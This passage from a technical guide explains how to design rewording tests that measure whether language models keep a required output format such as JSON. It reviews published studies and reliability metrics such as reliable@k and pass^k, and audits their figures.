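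The likely explanation depends on which model BioMistral was trained from. Pator describes BioMistral as a model without instruction tuning, in which case it never learned to follow such a request. Doll and colleagues, who modelled their own training on BioMistral's, write that its developers started from an instruction-tuned model. If so, the medical training removed an ability the model already had, and replay might have preserved it.

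## Designing and running a rewording test

Sorting failures by cause shows what went wrong under the prompts already in use, but not whether a different wording would have prevented it. To find out, a tester changes only the wording and measures how much more the results change than they do when the original prompt is rerun. This extra change is the *wording effect*. Nearly all published tests of this kind use general models, so they are better guides to method than to how a specialised model will behave.

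### Rewording, moving and dropping an instruction

The clinic's prompt has two parts, a question about the patient and an instruction about the JSON. The colleague who broke the clinic's program changed both at once, so the failure doesn't show which change mattered. A test should vary them separately:

| Change | Example from the clinic | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | "What is the most likely diagnosis, and why?", with the JSON instruction untouched | whether the form of the reply depends on how people ask |
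| Reword the format instruction | "Reply in JSON, with 'answer' and 'explanation' as the keys" | whether the model follows the same rule in other words |
| Move the format instruction | the same sentence before the case instead of after it | whether position matters |
| Drop the format instruction | no mention of JSON or keys | what the model writes by default |

Changes outside the format instruction can affect whether a program can read a reply. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave small open models five versions of each prompt, then asked in a follow-up request for a confidence between 0 and 1. After one rewording of the main prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in only 0.2% of cases on a test of film reviews, and in under 5% on two other tests. With three other versions, the rate ranged from 29% to 100% depending on the test. A moderate average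 over these versions would have hidden the failure under that one rewording.

Rewording the format instruction alone can matter just as much. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, set 100 short tasks with a required number of words and changed only the sentence that stated the number. Nine general models answered each version three times, and a program counted the words:

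| Instruction, for a target of eight words | Replies of the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly eight words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly eight words. | 48.2% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than eight. | 33.8% |

The second and third sentences are similar in length, so most of the 11.5-point gap between them probably comes from the number appearing later. Moving the number this way is a much smaller change than moving an instruction from one end of a prompt to the other.

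Using "avoid" in an instruction doesn't always hurt. When Zhan and colleagues tested a strict JSON requirement on six models, the version with "avoid" did best, at 20.6% against 13.1% for the plain instruction. The whole gain came from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7% to 55%. DeepSeek Chat fell from 71% to 62%, and the other four models never got above 6%. A model that fails almost every time has little room to get worse, so its stable score isn't evidence that wording doesn't matter.

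Removing the format instruction is a different test from rewording it, because a model can't break a rule that isn't in the prompt. For example, *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) uses two prompts that ask for a boxed answer and a deliberately minimal one that doesn't. The scorer takes the last number from any reply without a box. That is sensible for a study of reasoning, but a tester who counted missing boxes under the minimal prompt as format failures would be measuring the effect of leaving out the instruction.

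The answer itself can change too. Parikh gave 44 models questions with many equally good answers, with and without a request to reply only in JSON. When the models were asked to pick a word, the most common choice made up 41% of answers without the JSON request and 64% with it.

Adding a rule isn't a rewording either. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, a ban on code fences made Gemma's answers usable, but it gave the model information that the original prompt lacked. IFEval++ combines rephrased prompts with others that have an extra requirement or a different limit, so the largest drop that Dong and colleagues report, 61.8%, doesn't measure the effect of rewording alone. In their pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many test cases fail.

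If the required format changes, the scorer must change too. One of Karmakar and Chatterjee's prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, but their scorer checked only the first character of the reply. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge seemed to fall by 72–88%, and four of the five main models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Searching the same outputs for phrases such as "the correct answer is" recovered 94% of the loss on average. They therefore left this prompt out of their measure of sensitivity to wording.

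### Collecting wordings and checking that they match

The most useful wordings to test are ones people have written. The clinic could take them from earlier versions of its template, its request logs, and prompts colleagues wrote for similar tasks. A language model can generate more. The tester should finalise the list before running the test, because someone who picks wordings after seeing results can easily find a dramatic failure or avoid one.

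Generated rewordings are often faulty. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), people reviewed rewordings by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 and accepted between 33% and 92% of them, depending on the kind of change and the model. Swapping words for synonyms produced phrases like "trying to pacify the NAME2 down", which one annotator rejected as unrealistic and another accepted.

Faulty rewordings can make models look more sensitive to wording than they are. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares accuracy on original and reworded questions for 15 model configurations, which scored between 63% and 95% on the originals. All lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on the reworded versions. Strong and weak models may be about equally sensitive to wording, but the same pattern would appear if a few percent of the rewordings had changed the question's meaning.

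Every wording also has to state every rule in the output contract. A practical way to check two prompts is to look for an output that would satisfy one and break the other. If one exists, the prompts set different requirements and aren't rewordings of each other.

Programs can do part of this work. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) accepts a reworded problem only if it contains exactly the same numbers as the original. The clinic could apply the same check to its key names, allowed values and length limits. This would catch a 400-character limit changed to 40, but not "at most" changed to "at least".

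A language model can catch more of these errors if its prompt includes the code of the scoring functions. With this code, Dong and colleagues' checker flagged 898 of 900 prompts with deliberately inserted errors. Accidental errors may be harder to spot. Model judges can also be lenient. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded 50 reworded descriptions of tool parameters and gave none of them either of the two grades for a changed meaning. Yet the paper's example of a risky rewrite replaces "standard deviation" with "variance measure", which is a different quantity.

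Similarity scores are less useful. The prompts in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had an average similarity of 0.93, and 0.80 commonly counts as high, but two long prompts can score 0.93 even if one lacks a rule. The study also had three annotators judge whether each pair of prompts required the same task, which is much closer to what a tester needs to know.

A model may treat two wordings differently even when people all read them the same way. Zhan and colleagues asked five annotators whether each of their instructions required an exact number of words. All five said yes to both "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", but the models complied 12.2 points less often with the second. A rewording test should detect gaps like this.

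### Settings, repeated runs and paired comparisons

All wordings need the same decoding settings. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) argues for greedy decoding because it removes sampling randomness and leaves only differences caused by the prompt. But greedy decoding can turn a small shift in probability into a different key, as in the clinic's first example. If the production system samples, the main test should sample with the same settings.

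The tester should save the settings with every output, because memory and documentation are unreliable. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) corrects an earlier statement that certain calls used a temperature of 0. The models had sampled their initial answers at temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0, and several saved records had no temperature field.

With sampling, some outputs change even if the prompt doesn't, so the original prompt has to run several times as a control. *SCORE* (2025), a set of robustness tests, separates variation due to prompt changes from variation due to sampling by testing ten prompts in one task and five random seeds with a single fixed prompt in another. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), which studies models that grade responses, divides the variance in scores across equivalent versions by the variance across exact repeats.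 A ratio above 1 means that changing the presentation adds variation beyond chance.

For pass/fail results, it is easier to count changed verdicts. Let D(A, B) be the share of test cases that pass the format check under only one of the prompts A and B, and let D(A, A′) be the same share for two runs of A. Then

wording effect on individual cases = D(A, B) − D(A, A′)

Suppose the clinic runs 1,000 cases under each prompt and 900 outputs are valid each time. Both prompts have a 90% pass rate, but if 60 cases passed only under A and another 60 only under B, D(A, B) is 12%. If two runs of A disagree on 3% of cases, rewording accounts for the other 9 percentage points.

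This calculation works only if every wording runs on the same inputs, because otherwise a wording could look bad only because it was tested on harder cases. Results for the same case also tend to be similar across wordings, so a thousand cases under ten wordings provide less information than 10,000 separate cases would. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) uses a statistical model that groups the answers by question to account for this.

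The tester should also run all the wordings in shuffled order over the same period, and include the initial model if the aim is to measure the effect of specialisation. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared new answers to 262 reworded prompts with stored answers to the originals. Any change to a model or its serving software between the two collections would have affected the measured difference. The paper reports no reliable shift and limits this conclusion to the rewordings tested.

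### Eight models on a news task

Maiti and Chowdhury (2026), in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, ran a test with most of these features. They had eight general instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters classify 4,000 short news items, 1,000 from each of four categories.

The output contract required a JSON object with exactly three keys and no text around it. "label" had to be one of the four categories, "rationale_span" a passage of 5 to 10 words copied from the item, and "trigger_terms" a list of three different copied phrases of up to four words each. Each model answered every item three times under a base prompt and three times under each of three rewordings, at a temperature of 0.2, which produced 48,000 outputs per model. The researchers scored these outputs without repairing them.

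The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of outputs from which a program could extract a JSON object. The second is the percentage that Maiti and Chowdhury count as fully valid.

| Model | Base prompt | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6 / 50.3 | 31.2 / 0.7 | 97.9 / 58.0 | 30.9 / 8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7 / 51.0 | 14.8 / 8.8 | 27.8 / 15.2 | 96.0 / 44.7 |
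| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2 / 11.7 | 28.9 / 7.8 | 88.6 / 15.9 | 14.1 / 0.8 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 97.3 / 26.8 | 98.1 / 34.6 | 97.9 / 23.2 | 84.7 / 12.0 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 97.4 / 26.0 | 98.0 / 12.1 | 98.0 / 18.4 | 96.1 / 9.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 96.8 / 34.8 | 95.1 / 46.8 | 98.1 / 41.4 | 97.7 / 43.4 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 98.4 / 40.5 | 98.8 / 40.2 | 99.2 / 44.9 | 98.5 / 46.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.1 / 43.2 | 96.0 / 43.5 | 97.5 / 42.4 | 96.8 / 40.8 |

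For Qwen, rewording 1 cut extractable JSON from 98.6% to 31.2% and full validity from 50.3% to 0.7%. But its classifications hardly changed. A lenient search found the same label under both prompts for 94.1% of items. This measures agreement, not accuracy, which the paper doesn't report.

No wording was best for every model. Rewording 2 was the best prompt for Qwen and Olmo but one of the two that broke Llama's output. Falcon did better with every rewording than with the base prompt. LFM2's JSON stayed extractable throughout, but the share of its outputs that were fully valid fell from 26% to 9% under rewording 3. A tester who checked only whether JSON could be extracted would have missed that drop.

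Random variation between runs is far too small to explain Qwen's 67-point drop. Over three runs of the base prompt, at most 1.6% of the items switched between extractable and unextractable JSON, and 91.4% got the same verdict on full validity every time. Random switches also go in both directions, so they largely cancel out over 4,000 items.

Maiti and Chowdhury calculated this stability only for the base prompt. They could have done the same for each rewording, since they ran all of them three times. This would show whether Qwen fails on the same two-thirds of the items every time or on different ones, which matters to an engineer considering retries.

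### Auditing the news study

Ruling out chance leaves other possible causes. One is that the four prompts do not all have the same requirements. The base prompt and rewording 2 require "trigger_terms" to be a list, while rewordings 1 and 3 require only that it contain three distinct substrings. A single string containing all three substrings would satisfy rewording 1 but violate the base prompt.

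This difference matches Qwen's results almost perfectly. With the two prompts that mention a list, about 98% of its outputs had extractable JSON, compared with about 31% for the other two. The one failed output that the paper prints has the same fault:

`"trigger_terms": "Ryder Cup", "US", "golf"`

The square brackets around the phrases are missing, so the whole object is invalid. Rewording 1 doesn't ask for "a list of" phrases, so part of Qwen's collapse may come from that missing requirement rather than from the rewording. Adding "a list of" to the prompt and rerunning it would test this.

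Llama-3 doesn't fit that explanation. It did well with rewording 3, which doesn't mention a list, and badly with rewording 2, which does. The base prompt and rewording 2 both state the full contract, yet Llama-3's extractable JSON fell from 94.7% with the base prompt to 27.8% with rewording 2, while its labels agreed on 91.9% of the items. The drop is smaller than Qwen's, but it is better evidence of a wording effect.

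Truncation could still have contributed. The study capped outputs at 150 tokens and does not report why generation stopped. An object that meets the contract needs roughly half that, so it would fit on its own. But under every prompt, at most 15.4% of each model's outputs consisted only of JSON. If a rewording led Llama-3 to explain its choice before the object rather than after it, the cap could have cut the object off.

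The stored outputs could largely settle whether the 150-token cap explains the gap between prompts. The tester would count how many outputs reach exactly 150 tokens under each prompt and how many of those end inside an unfinished object. Rerunning with a cap of 500 tokens would then show whether the gap shrinks. Qwen's printed failure is a complete object with missing brackets, so a higher cap would not have fixed it.

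All four prompts forbid text outside the JSON object, but the check still counts outputs with such text as "fully valid". A strict parser would accept at most 13.6% of Qwen's outputs under the base prompt and at most 4.1% under rewording 1. Falcon never returned JSON alone under any prompt, so a strict test would have scored it zero every time and shown no wording effect.

The paper's example of a good output is not fully valid either. Its "rationale_span", "Riley proves he belongs", has four words, but the contract requires at least five.

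Maiti and Chowdhury also report "execution agreement" between the base prompt and each rewording, which they define as the share of items with valid outputs under both prompts. Their figure of 69.6% for Mistral and rewording 1 can't fit this definition, because only 43.2% of Mistral's outputs were valid under the base prompt, so at most 43.2% could be valid under both.

The reported agreement can't be the share of items with the same verdict either. Qwen had 50.3% valid outputs under the base prompt and 0.7% under rewording 1, so at least 49% of the items must have failed under both, but the reported agreement is only 16.4%. It could be the share of items where both outputs contained extractable JSON and got the same verdict, whether valid or invalid. That definition is consistent with all 24 printed comparisons, but only the code could confirm it.

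By that definition, Mistral is less stable than it seems. Both of its outputs had extractable JSON for 95.2% of the items, and the verdicts matched for 69.6% of all items and differed for 25.6%. Across three runs of the base prompt, 12.9% of the items had mixed verdicts. When one of three runs differs from the others, two of the three pairs disagree, so two runs would disagree on about 8.6% of the items. Rewording therefore changed the verdict about three times as often as repetition did, even though the average validity rate moved by only 0.3 points.

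A model can also score high on stability by failing consistently. Olmo had the same full-validity result in all three base runs on 94.5% of the items, the highest share of any model. But only 11.7% of its outputs were valid, so it failed all three times on about 85% of the items. These repeated failures account for most of its stability, although Maiti and Chowdhury suggest that Olmo meets the requirements consistently when it does produce JSON. Stability figures should therefore separate items that always pass from items that always fail.

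### Replies that leave the answer set

Liu and Meng (2026) found a much larger effect in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*. They wrote 150 requests of four types and five variants of each request, for 900 prompts in total. The variants changed the vocabulary, rearranged the sentence or expanded the request. They tested five compact general-purpose models at a temperature of 0. Some prompts were *closed-form*, meaning that the answer had to be a bare label or a single choice.

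Only about 22% of the replies to closed-form variants contained the correct label anywhere, and Liu and Meng report that about 78% fell outside the set of permitted answers. Many models replied in conversational prose, which an exact-match scorer would count as wrong.

The two percentages are hard to reconcile as stated. They add up to 100%, but a reply that gives a wrong label from the answer set belongs to neither group. Either almost no reply chose a wrong label, or the 78% includes wrong labels as well. Until that is clear, 78% is best treated as an upper limit on the share of replies outside the answer set.

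More importantly, it is unclear whether every variant still asked for a bare label. Liu and Meng describe rewriting the "substantive content" of a request and then checking for the format that "the original task asked for". Every variant may have repeated the format instruction, or some may have dropped it. If some dropped it, the study would partly measure what models do by default. The benchmark is public, so anyone who wants to use the 78% figure can first count how many variants still state the required form and the permitted labels.

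Comparison with the news study gives some reason to suspect that missing instructions caused the failures in Liu and Meng's study. Maiti and Chowdhury listed all four categories in every prompt, and even when Qwen's JSON broke, a lenient search usually found the same label. In Liu and Meng's study, the correct label was mostly absent from the reply. A model that wasn't given the label "positive" might well write "the reviewer loved it" and fail a search for whole words. The tasks and models also differ, so this remains a guess.

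The two studies also reach different conclusions about what predicts failure. Liu and Meng find that the type of task matters more than the model, while Maiti and Chowdhury emphasise differences between models. But Maiti and Chowdhury used only one task, so they could not have detected an effect of task type. In either case, a company would have to test its own task.

### Other causes to rule out

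A test setting can be the same for every wording and still affect some wordings more than others. The most common example is a token cap, which cuts off only long replies. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Claude Sonnet labelled online comments, either alone or with the comment they replied to. Including the earlier comment nearly quadrupled the rate of unreadable answers, from 0.08% to 0.31%. In most of these, the model had begun to explain its answer and hit the token limit.

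A reply can also be truncated because the model repeats itself. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's study, Qwen2.5-7B sometimes did this until it reached the 256-token cap, and the repetition interfered with the patterns they used to find its answers. Raising the cap would probably just produce more repetition, so the tester needs to read some of the truncated outputs before deciding what to change.

Unusually short replies may also come from an error in the test code. Zhan and colleagues got answers of about three words from two Gemini models even when the prompt asked for twelve. The saved replies had at most 15 tokens, far below the cap of 120, so truncation was an unlikely cause. But they had not kept the raw responses or the stop reasons, so they couldn't rule out an error in the code that extracted the text. They left both models out of the main comparisons.

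The chat template has to match the model and stay the same across wordings. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both model families received the same user text, each through its own official template. Maiti and Chowdhury do not state which template they used. If their models received plain text without turn markers, they might have kept writing after the JSON, which could help explain why so few outputs contained JSON alone.

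A system prompt can add format rules that the tester doesn't know about. Chat products usually include standing instructions, and some templates insert a default system message if the tester doesn't supply one. Zhan and colleagues avoided the chat products' instructions by calling the providers' APIs directly with no system prompt. If a model runs locally, the tester can print and read the full prompt after the template is applied.

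*Quantisation* stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which slightly changes the probabilities the model computes. If two keys are almost equally likely, this may change which one the model writes. Karmakar and Chatterjee loaded every model in the same 16-bit format. A specialised model and its initial model should also be compared in the same format, because comparing a 4-bit copy of one with a 16-bit copy of the other would mix the effect of training with the effect of compression. The final test should use the version that will run in production.

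Providers can also change a hosted model without changing its name. Zhan and colleagues list the exact identifier and access date for each model, including names such as "mistral-small-latest" that can point to a new version at any time. When they later ran the test with the longer and rearranged instructions, they left Qwen and Kimi out of the main analysis because they could no longer match the original configuration. Using a fixed version name reduces the risk that the model will change during the test. Rerunning the original prompt at the end also helps, because a change in its results would suggest that something other than the wording had changed.

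## Turning test results into reliability figures

A rewording test produces a grid with one row per input, one column per wording, and a pass or fail in each cell. A pass can mean a valid output or a joint success, as long as the tester states which. Each of the usual summaries of the grid leaves out something different. The invented results below are for four versions of the clinic's model, each tested on the same 1,000 cases under five wordings.

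| Version of the model | Pass rates | Mean | Best minus worst | Worst wording | Agreement | reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the same 50 cases every time | 95% for all five | 95% | 0 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Fails on 50 different cases each time | 95% for all five | 95% | 0 | 95% | 95% | 75% |
| Has one bad wording | 100% for four, 75% for one | 95% | 25 points | 75% | 95% | 75% |
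| Always writes the wrong key | 0% for all five | 0% | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

*Agreement* is the share of a case's five verdicts that match its majority verdict, averaged across cases. *reliable@5* is the share of cases that pass under all five wordings.

The mean estimates how often outputs will pass if people use the five wordings equally often. If 90% of requests use one template, that template's result should get 90% of the weight. The mean can hide a bad wording, which is why three quite different models in the table share a mean of 95%. In Maiti and Chowdhury's news study, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 29% full validity over four prompts, but the results for individual prompts ranged from 0.7% to 58%.

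The gap between the best and worst wordings shows how much the choice of template affects the overall pass rate. It misses changes that cancel out, so it is zero for a model that fails the same number of cases under every wording, even if the cases differ. The worst wording's pass rate is useful to a company whose customers write their own templates, because one of them may write a template that does as badly. That rate depends on how many wordings the tester tried, so the worst of five isn't comparable with the worst of thirty.

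The lowest pass rate measured among several wordings is also partly due to bad luck. If ten wordings all have a true pass rate of 95% and the tester runs each on its own 100 cases, the lowest measured rate will be about 92% on average. Rerunning the wording that scored lowest on new cases shows how much of its shortfall is real.

### Agreement and the older sensitivity indices

Agreement can be high because a model fails consistently, as with Olmo's stability in the news study. In the table, the model that always writes the wrong key scores 100%, which is higher than the scores of two models that pass 95% of the time. Agreement also can't fall below 60% with five pass/fail verdicts, because the majority always has at least three.

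*Hallucinations Live in Variance* applies the same idea to the replies themselves. For k rewordings of a prompt, the score is

PC@k = (number of times the most common reply occurs) / k

In one example, a small Qwen model was asked which planet is the largest. Its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and it gave its most common reply to only 20% of the rewordings. After compression, its agreement score rose to 60% because it answered six of the ten rewordings with "the largest planet is the sun". The paper therefore recommends reporting agreement only alongside accuracy.

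Its main result, that compression raised average agreement from 23.8% to 55.9%, should be treated with some caution. Separate tests with 50 prompts each show nothing close to that gain, with agreement rising from 29.6% to 31.6% on arithmetic and falling from 44.0% to 23.2% on factual questions. The researchers also work for a company that is seeking a patent on the work. On arithmetic, the uncompressed model's answers varied in format, so some of the disagreement may be about format rather than the numbers. A tester interested in format could separate the two by calculating agreement over the set of keys in each reply.

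Three earlier indices measure sensitivity in other ways. FormatSpread, which Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the gap between the best and worst accuracy over many prompt layouts. They varied separators, spacing and capital letters, and found gaps of up to 76 points for Llama-2-13B. ProSA (2024) compares results question by question. For pass/fail results, its score is the share of pairs of wordings that give different verdicts on the same question. POSIX (2024) measures how much the log probability of a reply written under one prompt changes under another prompt, adjusted for the reply's length.

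For the model that fails on different cases each time, ProSA's score would be 10% and FormatSpread's would be zero. POSIX can detect a shift in probability before it changes any output, but it needs access to the model's probabilities, and a large shift doesn't always change the reply. All three can give a perfect score to a model that always fails.

### Repeated runs and pass^k

reliable@k requires success on k different prompts. *pass^k* requires success on k runs of the same prompt, which measures how much randomness in decoding matters. The similar name *pass@k* means that at least one of k runs succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

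If case i passes with probability pᵢ on each run, its chance of passing k times in a row is pᵢᵏ, and pass^k is the average of this over all cases. Two models that both pass 90% of single runs can have different pass^5 scores. If every case has a 90% chance of passing, pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If 90% of the cases always pass and the rest never do, pass^5 is 90%.

A tester with more than k runs of a case can use all of them by averaging over every possible choice of k runs. If c of n runs pass, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, if five of six runs pass, the estimate for pass^4 is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or one third.

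### The bounds on reliable@k

Published tests often give a success rate for each wording but not reliable@k, though the rates do limit its possible values. Let p₁ to pₖ be the success rates under the k wordings, so that under wording j the model fails on a share 1 − pⱼ of the inputs. An input counts towards reliable@k only if the model succeeds on it under every wording.

reliable@k is highest when the failures overlap as much as possible. All of them then fall on the inputs where the worst wording fails, and every other input passes throughout. It is lowest when no input fails twice, because the shares of failures then add up. This gives

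1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₖ)] ≤ reliable@k ≤ the smallest of p₁ to pₖ

with zero as the lower bound if the left side is negative. For five wordings at 95% each, reliable@5 lies between 75% and 95%. If failures under different wordings are independent of each other, it is 0.95⁵, or 77%.

The measured value's position between the bounds helps locate the problem. If the clinic measures 94%, nearly the same cases fail under every wording, and it should examine those cases, which may contain quotation marks that break the JSON or histories so long that the output hits its cap. Rewording the prompt is unlikely to help. If the clinic measures 77%, most cases that fail under one wording pass under the others, so the model can produce the right format for almost all of them.

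A low position doesn't prove that the wording caused the failures. Random failures under sampled decoding would also give 77%, so the clinic should compare the result with pass^5 for its original prompt. If that is also 77%, rewording has added no instability. The position is uninformative when the bounds coincide, as they do at 75% for the model with one bad wording, but there the problem is already clear from the individual rates.

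### IFEval++

Dong and colleagues introduced reliable@k with IFEval++, which expands each of the 541 IFEval prompts into a group of ten, containing the original and nine related prompts that a language model wrote. Three of the nine rephrase the original. Three add an instruction that should not interfere with the existing ones and that the scoring program does not check. Three change a limit, such as the number of words, or change the task if the constraint has no adjustable limit, as with JSON output.

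A second language model checked every new prompt, and the process continued until each group had enough valid ones. In a further test, the checker caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts. It also flagged some of IFEval's own prompts, many of which were faulty. One required the letter "o" at least six times, but its scoring program accepted only responses with fewer than six. Another required an exact copy of a sentence that contained commas, but also banned commas. Dong and colleagues corrected the faulty prompts before testing any models.

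They then tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open, with strict prompt-level scoring. The third to fifth columns below give reliable@4 for the original prompt plus three related ones, and the last gives reliable@10 for the whole group of prompts.

| Model | Original prompt | With rephrasings | With added instructions | With changed limits or tasks | All ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
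| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Dong and colleagues report the difference between the second and last columns as a relative drop, from 18.3% for GPT-5 to 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B. In percentage points, the drops are 17.5 and 35.8. The order of the models also changes. Among the open models, Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th on the original prompts and seventh on reliable@10.

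Only the rephrasings in IFEval++ keep the request the same. Adding three of them to the original prompt lowered the score by 5.5 points for GPT-5, 3.2 for Llama-3.3-70B and 16.6 for Qwen3-0.6B. These are relative drops of 5.7% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for Qwen3-0.6B. The same number of added instructions lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 12.1 points, almost four times as much as rephrasing. For strong models, then, most of the instability in IFEval++ comes from changes to the request.

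The reliable@k score cannot rise as k grows, because each added prompt is another chance to fail. If a rephrasing fixes a case that failed under the original prompt, the score doesn't change. The drop from rephrasing therefore reflects the harm from rewording but none of the benefit, and the average pass rate over the four wordings may be no lower than the original's.

A weak model's large relative drop is also partly arithmetic, because a low pass rate compounds when every prompt in a group must pass. If Qwen3-0.6B passed each prompt 58% of the time and its failures were independent, its reliable@10 would be 0.4%. The measured figure was 22.2%, so the model tends to pass or fail whole groups together. A faulty rephrasing that got past the checker would lower every model's score, but GPT-5 passed all four prompts in 90.4% of the groups, so at most about a tenth of the groups can contain an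 impossible prompt.

Dong and colleagues also sampled each original prompt ten times at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Original prompt | pass^10 | reliable@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Running the same prompt ten times lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 20 points, more than half the drop from running ten related prompts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, because reliable@10, the related-prompt measure, includes changed requests and uses greedy decoding. A cleaner test would sample ten rephrasings at the same temperature as the ten repeats.

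### JSON in IFEval++

JSON output was among the least reliable of the 25 constraint types. Across six leading models, its average pass rate was 92.5%, but only 56.8% of JSON groups passed on all ten prompts. Only writing entirely in capital letters had a bigger drop between the two figures. Titles in double angle brackets dropped by 3 points.

The JSON percentages are consistent with 17 groups of ten prompts, or 170 outputs per model. On those counts, GPT-4.1 failed on 8 outputs and GPT-5 on 19, and each model passed all ten prompts in 9 of the 17 groups. GPT-4.1 therefore had one failure in each of the other eight groups, which puts its share of fully passed groups exactly at the lower bound. GPT-5 averaged more than two failures in each of the eight groups it did not fully pass.

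None of the 17 JSON tasks was consistently too hard for GPT-4.1, since it wrote valid JSON for nine of the ten prompts in every group where it failed. But each group mixes rephrasings with changed tasks and added instructions, so the failures may not come from wording. With only 17 groups, a score of 53% has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. The figures also don't cover the JSON keys, because IFEval doesn't check them.

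### Attempts to raise reliable@k

Dong and colleagues tried to predict which prompts a model would fail on, so that a system could choose a better prompt before generating anything. They measured each predictor by how often it ranks a prompt the model follows above one it doesn't, where 50% is chance. Asking Qwen3-8B for its confidence gave 55%, and using the probability it assigned to the prompt's text gave 50%. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state after it had processed the prompt reached 76%. They trained the classifier on 400 other prompts but picked the best layer using the test prompts, so 76% may be slightly too high, and even 76% is too low for choosing prompts automatically.

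Training helped when the examples resembled the test. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on new variants of IFEval prompts, paired with correct replies from Llama-3.3-70B, and its reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to over 45%. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, slightly lowered it. But the new variants came from the same 541 original prompts as the test, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with those tasks. Training on variants of half the originals and testing on variants of the other half would show how much of the gain carries over to new tasks.

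More reasoning before the answer usually improved reliability, especially for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. A system prompt that urged the model to follow instructions brought no improvement, and some that gave the model a persona cut reliable@10 by up to 8.2%.

The most effective remedy was to sample several replies and let a checking program pick one that passed. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B did better than Llama-3.3-70B did with one, and the gains levelled off at around 12 samples. The checker used the same rules as the final scorer, so the result shows what is possible with a perfect checker. That is realistic for a JSON schema, which a program can check exactly, but such a checker wouldn't help with a wrong diagnosis in the right format.

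### Current models on repeated easy questions

Newer models score higher than those tested in IFEval++, but they still lose several points when consistency is required. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

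*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with families of four questions, whose variants change the wording, the objects or the layout. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers. This combines pass^4 with reliable@4. The researchers sampled every question six times, without web search or code.

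The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter 16-answer measure, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on both, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Faisal reports 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the stricter measure and 18.6% for the weakest model.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It actually does so in 92.4%, much closer to the upper bound of 97.8%, so its errors cluster in a few families. But it doesn't fail those families every time. The five best models all scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough.

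These scores don't estimate failure rates on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. People also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions.

The exam also provides little evidence about output formats. Image perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and only 13 of the 136 families test strict instructions, including ones about format. The variants can also change the objects in a question, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The size of the gap does carry over to a format test, since a model that scores 98% on single answers can still score well below 98% on a group of related prompts.

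### Margins of error when inputs repeat

The 3/n rule for extractor audits also applies to format tests, so if 300 independent outputs contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, all 300 outputs would pass only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

Ten wordings of one input are worth less than ten separate inputs, and how much less depends on ρ, the correlation between two results on the same input. With N inputs and m wordings each, the results are worth

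N·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

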